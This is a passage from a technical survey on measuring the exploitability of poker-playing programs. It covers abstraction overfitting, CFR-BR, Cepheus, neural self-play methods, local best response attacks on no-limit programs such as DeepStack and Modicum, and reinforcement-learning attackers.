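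When that game is an abstraction, exploitability in the real game falls quickly at first and then slowly rises, even as exploitability in the abstract game keeps falling. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting. A follow-up paper, *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012), gave figures for two abstractions with about 57 million information sets each. In one, real-game exploitability fell to a low of 277 mbb/h after 45 minutes on a 48-core machine and then climbed to 305. In the other, it fell to 241 within the first hour and then climbed to 289. A developer who could measure only exploitability in the abstract game would have seen steady improvement and missed the rise.

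Altering the payoffs had a small effect in the opposite direction. Polaris, the Alberta program that played human professionals in 2008, combined five policies. For four of them, the developers had changed the payoffs during training to encourage aggressive play, expecting this to win more from weak opponents but introduce a mistake that a strong opponent could exploit. Johanson and colleagues scored all five in the unaltered game, along with a reference policy for the smaller of the two abstractions.

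| Policy | Information sets in the abstraction | Change to payoffs during training | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 266 million | none | 235.3 |
| Orange | 266 million | all wins 7% larger | 227.5 |
| Peach | 266 million | wins by an opponent's fold 7% larger | 228.3 |
| Reference | 115 million | none | 266.8 |
| Red | 115 million | showdown losses 7% smaller | 257.2 |
| Green | 115 million | showdown losses and wins by a fold both 7% smaller | 263.7 |

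Every altered policy was slightly less exploitable than the unaltered one from the same abstraction. The researchers then varied the bonus for winning from −25% to 25% in another abstraction. Exploitability was 267.2 with no bonus, 261.2 with a bonus of 4% and 261.4 with 7%. They suggest that the changes in play may mask some of the errors caused by abstraction, but they did not test this. The gains are only 1% to 4%, but they matter because a policy trained for the wrong payoffs should not beat a true optimum, so the abstract equilibrium could not have been the least exploitable policy available.

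### CFR-BR: training against a real-game best response

The 2012 paper solved this by restricting only one player to the abstraction. Player 1 must treat all the hands in a bucket alike, while player 2 may use every detail of the real game. Player 1's equilibrium policy is then the least exploitable policy that the abstraction can express, because it minimises the most that an unrestricted opponent can win. Adding buckets cannot make player 1 worse off, since a policy can always treat two buckets the same way.

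Solving the lopsided game directly with CFR would take 140 terabytes of memory for player 2 alone. The new algorithm, CFR-BR, avoids this by having player 2 play a best response to player 1's current policy at each iteration. To see why this still leads to an equilibrium, let $\pi^t$ be the two players' policies at iteration $t$. Player $i$'s average regret after $T$ iterations is

$$R_i^T = \frac{1}{T}\max_{\pi_i'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^t) - u_i(\pi^t)\Big].$$

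A player's average regret is how much more the player would have earned per iteration by using the best single policy throughout. If the players' average regrets are at most $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ by deviating from their average policies. Player 2 plays a best response at every iteration, which earns at least as much as any fixed policy would have, so player 2's regret is never positive. The bound therefore depends only on player 1's regret, which CFR reduces towards zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

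A full best response takes 76 CPU-days, far too long to repeat at every iteration. The practical version therefore samples one set of early public cards per iteration, computes player 2's best response only for the part of the game after those cards, and then discards that response. In the first rounds of betting, player 2 learns by ordinary CFR. If the switch from CFR to best responses comes after the second round, storing player 2 takes about one gigabyte on a 48-core machine.

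Johanson and colleagues first tested CFR-BR on a two-round version of hold'em small enough for CFR to solve with an unabstracted opponent. It converged to the same exploitability as that solution. They then moved to full limit hold'em. The CFR column below shows the usual approach, with both players in the abstraction.

| Game | Information sets in the abstraction | CFR (mbb/h) | CFR-BR (mbb/h) |
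|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round hold'em, 5 buckets | 1,790 | 144 | 81 |
| Two-round hold'em, 570 buckets | 41,000 | 103 | 25 |
| Limit hold'em, 10 buckets | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| Limit hold'em, 9,000 buckets | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Limit hold'em, abstraction of Hyperborean 2011 | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

Before CFR-BR, the least exploitable policy known for the game was the 2011 version of Hyperborean, at 104 mbb/h. CFR-BR produced less exploitable policies from abstractions a hundred times smaller. With only two buckets, it produced a policy that fits on a 1.44-megabyte floppy disk and is exploitable for 218 mbb/h, which makes it less exploitable than five of the seven programs from 2010. Much of the earlier programs' weakness therefore came from how their developers chose a policy within the abstraction, not from the information the abstraction left out.

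CFR-BR cut exploitability by two thirds or more, but its policies did worse than the CFR policies in ordinary play. In matches between policies from the same abstraction, the CFR-BR policies lost to the CFR policies by about 24 to 26 mbb/h with 10 buckets and 17 to 19 with 9,000. They could not have won these matches, because an equilibrium of the abstract game does not lose on average to any policy within that abstraction. But they also lost more than the CFR policies did to Hyperborean 2011, which used a much finer abstraction and was the kind of opponent they were likely to meet.

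### Cepheus and the near-solution of limit hold'em

Three years later, *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented Cepheus, a policy with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h. The solver merged only strategically identical hands, so it worked on the real game and the overfitting seen in abstractions could not occur.

Even with equivalent suits merged, the game has hundreds of times more information sets than the largest simplified version that CFR had solved before. The team used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, and compressed the stored values from 262 terabytes to under 11. The computation took 900 core-years, over 68 days on 4,800 processors. The team then measured the resulting strategy's exploitability with the accelerated best response calculation from 2011.

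The title's "solved" has a specific meaning, which Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of the paper, spell out. They call a game essentially weakly solved if a human lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish the policy from a perfect one. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and who always uses the best response. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so at 95% confidence the smallest detectable loss is

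$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per hand},$$

or about 1 mbb/h. Cepheus falls just below this threshold. Its worst possible opponent would still have about a one-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play.

An exact score this low also tightly bounds the value of the game. The dealer's policy guarantees the dealer a minimum average payoff, and the other seat's policy limits the average payoff any dealer can get. The true value lies between these two numbers, and the gap between them is NashConv, which is twice the averaged exploitability, or about 2 mbb/h. Bowling and colleagues used such bounds to prove that the dealer has an advantage, as poker players had long believed.

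In limit hold'em, even an opponent that knows Cepheus's full policy can win only 0.986 mbb/h against it, so it matters little how much less a realistic opponent would win. This largely settles the question that earlier programs left open. Cepheus still might not win the most in a tournament of weaker programs, because its policy does not adapt to their mistakes.

### Exact scores for neural policies

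Cepheus stores probabilities for every decision point, whereas a neural network has to choose well in situations it never saw in training. Rudolph and colleagues argue that this makes small benchmarks misleading. An agent learning Leduc poker repeatedly visits the same few information sets, and its score depends on how precisely it matches an equilibrium there. In a larger game, it has to play reasonably across a vast number of information sets it has never visited. The five games in their comparison have between 6 and 27 million information sets.

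They used these games to test a widespread belief about learning through self-play. Policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's action probabilities to increase its reward, can cycle through strategies when they train against themselves. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner who favours rock gives its opponent a reason to favour paper, which then makes scissors attractive. Researchers had responded with neural versions of algorithms that provably approach an equilibrium.

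A newer policy gradient method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), gave Rudolph and colleagues a reason to doubt that this extra machinery was necessary. At each information set, it replaces the current policy $\pi_t$ with the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\, D(\pi \,\|\, \rho) - \frac{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)}{\eta}.$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two policies differ, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the weight of the last two terms. The first term favours actions with higher estimated values. The second keeps the policy close to a reference policy $\rho$, which keeps play close to random if $\rho$ is uniform. The third limits how far the policy can move in one step. PPO and PPG, two general-purpose policy gradient methods, have components that serve the same three purposes. Rudolph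 and colleagues therefore predicted that PPO and PPG, with suitable settings, would do at least as well as the specialised methods.

For each of seven algorithms in each of five games, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. They then retrained the best five combinations with ten new seeds each, so that a lucky first run could not decide the result. The 7,000 runs, of 10 million steps each, took over 345,000 CPU-hours.

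| Algorithm | How it learns | Exploitability compared with the other algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, PPO, PPG | General policy gradient methods | Lowest overall, with little difference between the three |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which it resets periodically | Close to the best in some games, usually worse |
| NFSP | Learns a best response to the average of its earlier policies | Close to the best in some games, usually worse |
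| PSRO | Learns best responses to an equilibrium among its earlier policies | Mostly far worse, though some runs reached an equilibrium in 3×3 Dark Hex |
| ESCHER | Neural version of CFR | Far worse in every game |

Head-to-head matches gave a similar ranking. The researchers conclude only that the specialised methods failed to outperform the general ones. Four of their five games are variants of tic-tac-toe or Hex on a 3×3 board. NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER each represent a family of algorithms, some with dozens of variants that might do better. The researchers also had to choose settings for methods they expected to lose, which is why they published every run. Early experiments suggested that all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so the ranking might change with longer training.

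NashDreamer, by Holeček and Lisý, addresses a different problem, the number of games an agent must play to learn. It trains a neural model of the game from real play, then generates imagined games for training the policy. Holeček and Lisý ran R-NaD and MMD with and without this model, using ten seeds each, and computed exact NashConv in the real game. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, R-NaD with the model reached the final score of ordinary R-NaD after about a quarter as many real interactions. It also stayed ahead of a version of R-NaD that reused stored games. In a five-card version of Goofspiel, where players bid cards for a series of prizes, R-NaD reached a similar final score with or without the model, but needed far fewer real interactions with it. The model also sped up MMD's learning in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, but made little difference in five-card Goofspiel because MMD already learned that game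 quickly without it.

In Leduc poker, the model made the policy more exploitable. With the default settings, the model never learned to distinguish the possible deals, so the policy trained on a distorted version of the game. Reducing two coefficients in the model's training objective brought exploitability back to about the level of R-NaD with stored games, although the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card. The problem resembles overfitting to an abstraction, since in both cases a policy improves in a substitute game and may get worse in the real one. Holeček and Lisý could detect it because they computed the best response in the real game.

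### Scoring abstractions and search programs

Researchers have also used exact best responses to compare abstractions in parts of no-limit hold'em. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) tested whether a language model could build an abstraction from a description of the rules. The model, GPT-5.5, proposed features such as how easily a later card could beat a hand, and scored every hand on each feature from 0 to 1. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped hands with similar scores into buckets. Li and Huang solved each abstraction with 2,000 iterations of CFR and computed an exact best response to the resulting policy in the original game.

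The test games were two no-limit poker endgames that start after the fourth public card. The usual baseline groups hands by expected strength, the chance of winning against a random hand. Exploitability is given as a fraction of the pot, and the language model's scores are averages over ten runs.

| Public cards | Buckets | Expected strength | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 9, 9, 10 | 20 | 0.0335 | 0.0437 |
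| 7, 9, 9, 10 | 50 | 0.0192 | 0.0142 |
| 7, 9, 9, 10 | 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0036 |
| 10, 6, ace, 7 | 20 | 0.1088 | 0.1359 |
| 10, 6, ace, 7 | 50 | 0.0592 | 0.0483 |
| 10, 6, ace, 7 | 100 | 0.0256 | 0.0102 |

With 100 buckets, the language model's abstraction cut exploitability by about 62% on average, but with 20 buckets it did worse than the expected-strength baseline. A stronger conventional method, which also considers how the last card may change a hand's strength, still did much better at 50 buckets, with scores of 0.0053 and 0.0254. Two smaller language models did not reliably beat the baseline on either endgame.

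Because a language model may have been trained on much writing about poker, Li and Huang also invented a betting game, ROVER Trials, in which each player has a hidden vehicle and the terrain is revealed between two rounds of betting. With 5 buckets, GPT-5.5's abstraction had 8% lower exploitability than a simple ranking of vehicles, and with 30 buckets it had 34% lower. When the comparison method also measured how much each vehicle's performance varied with the terrain, the differences were within the margin of error. These results suggest that the method does not depend on memorized poker advice.

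Li and Huang's scores measure an abstraction together with the policy CFR finds in it, so they do not isolate the quality of the abstraction. Johanson and colleagues' 2012 results show that CFR can produce a policy far more exploitable than the best one an abstraction allows. For this reason, they recommended comparing abstractions with CFR-BR, and found that three abstractions of equal size ranged from 87 to 107 mbb/h. Li and Huang's scores are the relevant ones for someone who plans to use CFR, but a different solver might change the ranking.

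In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of a search program, and they kept versions that won more games. As a check, they then measured exact exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. The rewritten search procedure was less exploitable than a standard one in all three games. In Leduc, it did better with 100 simulated games per move than the standard search did with 1,000.

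Exploitability in Leduc and Liar's Dice was lowest with rewritten rules for suggesting moves and evaluating positions. Also adding a rewritten procedure for guessing the opponent's hidden cards or dice raised it from 0.907 to 1.207 in Leduc and from 0.475 to 0.570 in Liar's Dice. The procedure bases its guesses on the opponent's actions, and a best response can choose actions that make those guesses wrong. Even 0.907 is a poor score in Leduc, since always folding scores 1.

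Exact scores still quickly become infeasible to compute as games grow. In *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček and Lisý (2025) trained an agent that learns an abstraction from play and searches within it before each move. They calculated exploitability in five-card Goofspiel and a small version of Oshi-Zumo, another bidding game, and found the agent less exploitable than R-NaD when the abstraction was large enough. Some exploitability remained even when the abstraction had room for every information set, mainly because the learned model mispredicted rewards.

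For Goofspiel with 10, 13 and 15 cards, Kubíček and Lisý could report only win rates against R-NaD, from 54% to 80%. Holeček and Lisý also had no exact scores for 13-card Goofspiel and for Battleship on a 5×5 board. They trained attackers instead, and warn readers not to compare the attackers' winnings with exact NashConv. An agent that wins 80% of its games against R-NaD may still lose nearly all of its games against an opponent that nobody has trained.

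## Local best response: a one-step search against no-limit poker programs

Nobody can compute an exact best response in full no-limit hold'em, but the winnings of any legal attacker give a lower bound on a program's exploitability. In 2016, Lisý and Bowling introduced a very simple attacker called local best response (LBR). It looks one action ahead, assumes that nobody will bet after that, and takes the action that looks most profitable. LBR won several big blinds per hand from some of the best no-limit programs of the time.

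### How the attacker chooses an action

LBR cannot see the victim's cards, but it can query the victim's policy. It uses the policy to track how likely the victim is to hold each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. Poker players call this probability distribution a range. At the start, LBR rules out every hand that contains one of its own two cards, which leaves 1,225 equally likely hands. When the victim takes action $a$ in public state $s$, LBR updates the range by Bayes' rule:

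$$P(h) \;\leftarrow\; \frac{P(h)\,\pi(a\mid s,h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,\pi(a\mid s,h')}.$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability that the victim holds hand $h$, and $\pi(a \mid s,h)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ with that hand. Suppose half of the range is strong and half is weak, and the victim bets 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand rises from 50% to $0.45/(0.45+0.15) = 75\%$. LBR's range is exact and covers each hand separately, even if the victim groups its hands crudely.

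LBR then values each action by the chips it expects to gain from this point on, so folding is worth 0. Let $B$ be the size of the pot, $c$ the amount LBR must add to call, and $w$ its probability of winning a showdown. To find $w$, LBR deals out every possible combination of the remaining public cards and averages its results against the range. If it calls and nobody bets again, it expects to gain

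$$U(\text{call}) = wB - (1-w)\,c.$$

A bet can also win at once, because the victim may fold. For each bet size, LBR looks up how often the victim would fold each hand and averages over the range, which gives the fold probability $f$. It then multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the victim does not fold it, rescales the range, and computes a new showdown probability $w_a$ against the hands that remain. If $a$ is the size of the bet, on top of anything LBR must call, the bet is worth

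$$U(a) = fB + (1-f)\big[w_a(B+a) - (1-w_a)(c+a)\big].$$

Suppose the pot is 4 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and LBR is considering a bet of 4. The victim would fold half the time. LBR wins 45% of showdowns if it checks, and 35% if it bets and the victim calls. The two actions are worth

$$U(\text{check}) = 0.45 \times 4 = 1.8,$$

$$U(\text{bet}) = 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5\,(0.35 \times 8 - 0.65 \times 4) = 2.1,$$

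so LBR bets. Its chance of winning a showdown drops after a call because the victim has folded its weaker hands. Almost all the value of the bet comes from those folds. If the victim folded only 40% of the time and the other numbers stayed the same, betting would be worth 1.72 and LBR would check.

LBR assumes that betting then stops, which is usually false, since the victim may raise and LBR may bet again later. This can lead LBR to choose badly, but the bound still holds because LBR uses the estimates only to pick its actions, and its score is what it wins against the victim's real policy.

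### Playing the hands and paying for them

LBR plays ordinary hands against the victim without computing a complete policy in advance, and its average winnings estimate the lower bound. For each setting, Lisý and Bowling dealt 50,000 hands and played each one twice, swapping the seats the second time, so always folding would lose 750 mbb/h. To reduce the effect of luck further, they averaged each result over all the hands the victim could have held in the same line of play. Together, the two techniques narrowed the confidence intervals by about 20%.

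LBR spends most of its running time querying the victim. With $n$ bet sizes, a hand can take up to $1{,}326n + 1$ times as long as in an ordinary match, or about 74,000 times for 56 sizes. If the program solves for all its possible hands in one computation, as programs that search during play generally do, the factor is only about $n+1$. Most of the programs in the experiment looked up stored policies over a shared network drive. A batch of 1,000 hands took up to half an hour when LBR could only fold or call, and generally up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes. One 24-core machine ran 10 to 20 batches at once, so 100,000 hands would take at most about 80 hours.

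Some programs make random choices internally, which makes their exact action probabilities hard to obtain. LBR can estimate these probabilities by querying the same situation many times and averaging the answers. The victim's actual move must come from a new, independent draw, so that the samples don't reveal it. Sampling errors make LBR's range less accurate and may reduce its winnings, but the result is still a valid lower bound on exploitability.

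### Why LBR often does better by waiting

Lisý and Bowling first tried LBR on players that ignore their cards. Against one that always calls, a best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won 34 when it could make pot-sized and all-in bets in every round. It went all in as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, and later cards sometimes made it the underdog. When LBR had to check or call through the first two rounds, it won 49. If it waits until the last round to bet, it wins the full 50 in expectation.

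Whether LBR gains by waiting until the last two rounds to act depends on its opponent and on which actions it may take. One test player called half the time and otherwise raised by a random amount. When LBR could only fold or call, it won 7.1 big blinds per hand from this player if it could fold in any round, and 16.2 if it could fold only in the last two. Against a player that chose among all legal actions at random, restricting folds to the last two rounds cut LBR's winnings from 15.7 to 2.2. When LBR could also bet in those two rounds, it won 80.7 from the random player, which folds half its hands to an all-in bet regardless of their strength.

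### Results against the competition programs

The main experiment used four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Hyperborean 2013 and 2014 came from the University of Alberta, and Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in 2016. All four used strategies computed by running a form of CFR on an abstraction of the game. Lisý and Bowling also approached the developers of the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, but they could not support a test before the paper's deadline.

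The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h, with 95% confidence intervals. The largest set of bets contained 55 bet sizes, from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus an all-in bet. In rounds where LBR was not choosing actions, it always checked or called.

| Bets LBR could make | Rounds in which LBR chose | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
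| None, only fold or call | All four | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| None, only fold or call | Last two | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | 390 ± 55 |
| Pot-sized or all-in | Last two | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| Those in the victim's abstraction | Last two | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
| 56 sizes | All four | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
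| 56 sizes | Last two | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Each setting is a separate legal attacker, so the highest score in each column is the best lower bound for that program. Act1 has the lowest such bound, 3,302 mbb/h, with a confidence interval that goes down to 3,180. Every program could therefore lose more than four times as much to an attacker as it would by folding every hand. By contrast, the winning margin in each match among the top three programs in 2016 was less than 24 mbb/h.

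Strong programs that are not designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes win far less than LBR does. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) ranks poker agents, including language models, by their results against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program that approximates an equilibrium. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/h. LBR, which searches only one action ahead, won about twenty times as much from the 2016 version of Slumbot.

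The scores depend heavily on the settings. Slumbot's score ranged from 496 to 4,020. The highest came with only two bet sizes, and allowing 56 sizes in the same rounds lowered it to 3,763. Extra options can never hurt a true best response, which can ignore them, but LBR may choose a bet that looks good immediately and miss a larger profit later, for example by making the victim fold before it has put more chips in the pot.

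LBR's settings can reverse which of two programs appears more exploitable. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes Act1 as 1,300 mbb/h less exploitable than Slumbot by this measure, although the two were within 20 mbb/h of each other in direct play. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, the difference is only 461 mbb/h. When LBR may use those sizes in all four rounds, Act1 loses more than three times as much as Slumbot. The results show that both programs are very exploitable, but not which is worse, because LBR gives only lower bounds.

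### Merged hands and missing bet sizes

An abstraction simplifies no-limit hold'em by merging similar hands and leaving out most bet sizes. When an opponent makes a bet outside the abstraction, the program treats it as one of the bets the abstraction includes, a step called translation. Either simplification could have caused the losses.

To separate them, Lisý and Bowling limited LBR to the bets in the two Hyperborean programs' own abstractions. The programs had prepared for every betting sequence LBR could then produce, so no translation was needed. They still lost 4,743 and 4,789 mbb/h. Lisý and Bowling attribute these losses to merged hands, reasoning that such programs had generally come close to an equilibrium of their abstract games. Letting LBR use all 56 bet sizes raised the 2013 version's loss by about 300 mbb/h but did not raise the 2014 version's.

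They did not know exactly which bets Slumbot and Act1 had in their abstractions, but such programs almost always include the pot-sized and all-in bets. Using only those two bets, LBR won 4,020 from Slumbot and 2,597 from Act1. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* later attributes the exploitability that LBR uncovered to translation, but these results suggest that the main cause was the merging of hands.

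Missing bet sizes could still do a lot of harm. The comparison measures how much more LBR won when it had more bets to choose from, but LBR often uses extra bets badly, so a better attacker might have gained much more from them.

### A program that kept every hand separate

Lisý and Bowling tested the effect of missing bets more directly on a program that merged no hands. This was possible because the program was built with only four actions (fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in) and played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. Even so, according to Moravčík and colleagues, its policy filled almost two terabytes and took about 14 CPU-years to compute.

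"Hard" translation replaces a given unfamiliar bet with the same known bet every time, while "soft" translation chooses at random between known bets. For soft translation, LBR estimated the program's action probabilities from ten samples.

| Attacker | Translation | Attacker's winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Full best response, limited to the program's own bets | Not needed | 90 |
| LBR with the program's own bets, last two rounds | Not needed | −536 ± 87 |
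| LBR with the minimum bet, 2, 4 and 8 times the pot, and all-in | Hard | 1,849 |
| LBR with 56 sizes, all four rounds | Hard | 1,607 ± 76 |
| LBR with 56 sizes, last two rounds | Hard | 2,403 ± 87 |
| LBR with 56 sizes, last two rounds | Soft | 1,981 ± 224 |

The first two rows use the same set of bets but differ by 626 mbb/h. The program had a real weakness within those bets, and LBR missed it and lost heavily. People usually trust a failed attack because the same method succeeds where the answer is known, but that reason doesn't apply here. LBR is good at finding large, frequent mistakes of the kind that merged hands produce. Against a program that makes only small mistakes, LBR can lose more through its own bad decisions than it wins.

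The remaining rows show how misleading a negative score can be. The program seemed safe against an attacker that used only familiar bets, but an attacker that used a few unfamiliar bet sizes won 1,849 from it, more than twice what a player loses by always folding. One version of LBR lost 536 to the program, even though the program's exploitability in the full game was at least 2,403.

Soft translation appears to have reduced the damage somewhat, but LBR had only sampled probabilities in that test, so some of the reduction may be due to a weaker attacker. Lisý and Bowling conclude that a program which keeps every hand separate can consider only a very sparse set of bets, which leaves it highly exploitable in a different way. They expected low exploitability in no-limit hold'em to require a substantially different approach.

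### DeepStack

DeepStack, introduced the following year, took such an approach. Each time it must act, it solves a small game that starts from the actual public cards and pot, so it never has to translate an opponent's bet. Early in a hand, when solving to the end would take too long, a neural network estimates the value of the positions where the search stops.

Moravčík and colleagues ran LBR against DeepStack in four settings and compared the results with those for Hyperborean 2014, Slumbot and Act1. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h. Where no bets are listed for a round, LBR could call and, in some cases, fold.

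| Bets LBR could make | Always fold | The three competition programs | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 407 to 721 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized or all-in, last two rounds | 750 | 2,597 to 4,020 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 750 | 3,302 to 4,675 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 sizes, second round only | 750 | 847 to 1,227 | −602 ± 214 |

The column for always folding shows that LBR can miss much of a player's exploitability in the first setting. The always-folding player checks when it faces no bet, so an attacker who never bets cannot make it fold its big blind. LBR then wins only 250, a third of the player's true exploitability. All three competition programs lost more than the always-folding player did in each of these settings.

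The test in the last row was meant to find a specific weakness. DeepStack relies most on its neural network in the second round, so errors in the network's estimates should hurt it most there. LBR lost 602. The researchers also varied the bets that DeepStack considered for its own next action and reran the most successful setting for 10,000 hands against each version. LBR lost between 383 and 479, with margins of error of nearly 220. Those margins are too wide to show which version of DeepStack was best, but LBR lost significantly to all of them.

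The comparison is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the large flaws LBR had found in abstraction-based programs, but it doesn't show how exploitable DeepStack is. The program with unmerged cards also beat LBR by several hundred mbb/h in some settings, even though it was highly exploitable. Moravčík and colleagues accept this, and write that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search. Their summary table lists DeepStack's score as 0, next to 4,020 for Slumbot, with a note that LBR found no positive lower bound. A reader who misses the note could mistake the 0 for DeepStack's measured exploitability.

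Theory provides a separate reason to expect low exploitability, though it does not fully cover the program that played. If the neural network's values have errors below $\varepsilon$ and DeepStack runs $T$ iterations of CFR at each decision, its exploitability is less than

$$k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. This would be the upper bound that LBR cannot provide. But to act at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes in its search, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, also prove that their program ReBeL approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and they demonstrate this convergence in Liar's Dice.

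### Modicum and its milder tests

Modicum, a program that needed far less computing power, won by even larger margins. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) describes the program, which was built with 700 core-hours of computation and plays on a four-core processor. When Modicum's search stops early, it lets the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand, so it has to prepare for more than one kind of opponent.

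Two versions of LBR played against Modicum. The first could fold or bet three quarters of the pot on its first action, and after that could only fold or call. Modicum beat it by 570 ± 42 mbb/h. The second made the same opening bet, then could choose in the second round from bet sizes that Modicum's stored policy did not contain. In the last two rounds it could only fold or call. Modicum beat this version by 1,377 ± 115 mbb/h.

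These figures cannot be compared with DeepStack's, because the attackers had different options. They also come from easier tests than the ones that exposed the competition programs, because neither attacker could bet in the last two rounds, where LBR had won the most. Against Slumbot, LBR had won 4,020 in its most successful setting but 1,227 when it could bet only in the second round. Brown and colleagues chose this restriction because Modicum solves to the end of the game from the third round on and relies on approximate values only before that. The tests therefore measure how Modicum handles unfamiliar bets in the early rounds, but they leave out the most successful attack.

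Brown and colleagues could measure the benefit of their method exactly in no-limit flop hold'em, a smaller game that ends after the second betting round. The opponent opened with a bet of three quarters of the pot, but the program's abstraction contained only half-pot and full-pot bets. When the search gave the opponent one way to continue, the program was more exploitable than one that used translation. With 16 ways to continue, it was almost as hard to exploit as if the abstraction had included the bet from the start.

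### A 2026 agent and longer searches

An agent that learns to bet any amount can avoid translation without searching during play. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, trained such an agent by self-play for four days, without merging hands. Its neural network chooses bet sizes from a combination of bell curves and learns where to centre them. Over 900,000 hands, the agent was level with a recent version of Slumbot, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h.

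Its LBR score was −1,622.7 ± 158.9, but the main text does not state whether this is the agent's winnings or LBR's. The caption for the plot of scores during training describes head-to-head performance against different methods, which suggests that the winnings are the agent's. If so, the agent is exploitable for at least about twice what always folding loses, a very large weakness that its even match with Slumbot did not reveal. If the score is instead LBR's winnings, as in Lisý and Bowling's tables, LBR lost badly and the result gives no useful lower bound on exploitability.

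LBR would be more informative against strong programs if it looked further ahead. Lisý and Bowling note that a longer search, or a better estimate of how the hand will continue, would still produce a valid lower bound but would take much more computation. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) shows how to limit that computation when the victim's policy is fixed for the whole game. The attacker can then find its best response in one backward pass through the search tree instead of the many iterations of CFR, and it has to search only from the histories in its current information set.

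LBR depends on a program being able to calculate the exact value of a poker position by dealing out the remaining cards, assuming both players check until the showdown. Most games have no equally simple way to estimate what happens after the next move, and Timbers and colleagues point out that the estimates used in LBR have historically been hand-crafted. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit poker programs, uses LBR alongside an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which has to learn how the rest of the hand will go.

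## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can learn which positions are good by playing the victim repeatedly, instead of relying on a hand-made formula as local best response does. Researchers can train such an attacker in almost any game they can simulate. The attacker's winnings still give only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

### Freezing the victim leaves a one-player problem

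Standard reinforcement learning assumes that an action in a given situation always leads to each outcome with the same probability. This assumption fails when two players learn at the same time, because the results of each player's actions change as the other improves. If the victim is frozen, the assumption holds again, because the victim's moves have fixed probabilities and can be treated as chance events, as in the exact calculation.

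Let $Q(I,a)$ be the average payoff the attacker can expect if it takes action $a$ at information set $I$ and plays as well as possible from then on. Then

$$Q(I,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u + \max_{a'} Q(I',a')\,\big].$$

Here $u$ is any payoff the attacker receives before its next turn, and $I'$ is the information set it faces at that turn. If the game ends first, the second term is zero. The average is over chance events and the victim's moves. A policy that always takes the action with the highest $Q$ is optimal in this one-player problem, so it is a best response to the victim. The exact recursion finds the same policy by visiting every game state. A learner estimates $Q$, or the policy itself, from sampled games, so it can work in games too large to enumerate, but the policy it finds may be far from optimal.

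Holeček and Lisý trained attackers for the two games in which they could not compute exact scores. They used PPO with the same settings as their MMD agent, but removed a divergence penalty and a bonus for random play. Self-play learners use such terms to keep their strategies from cycling, which is not a risk against a fixed opponent. Each attacker trained for 3,000 gradient steps, a tenth as many as the most heavily trained victim. They considered this enough because beating one fixed opponent is much easier than finding an equilibrium.

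They trained ten attackers against each victim and reported the highest score, which is the tightest of the ten lower bounds. But the best attacker should be scored again on new games, because the highest of ten noisy averages is likely to be partly due to luck.

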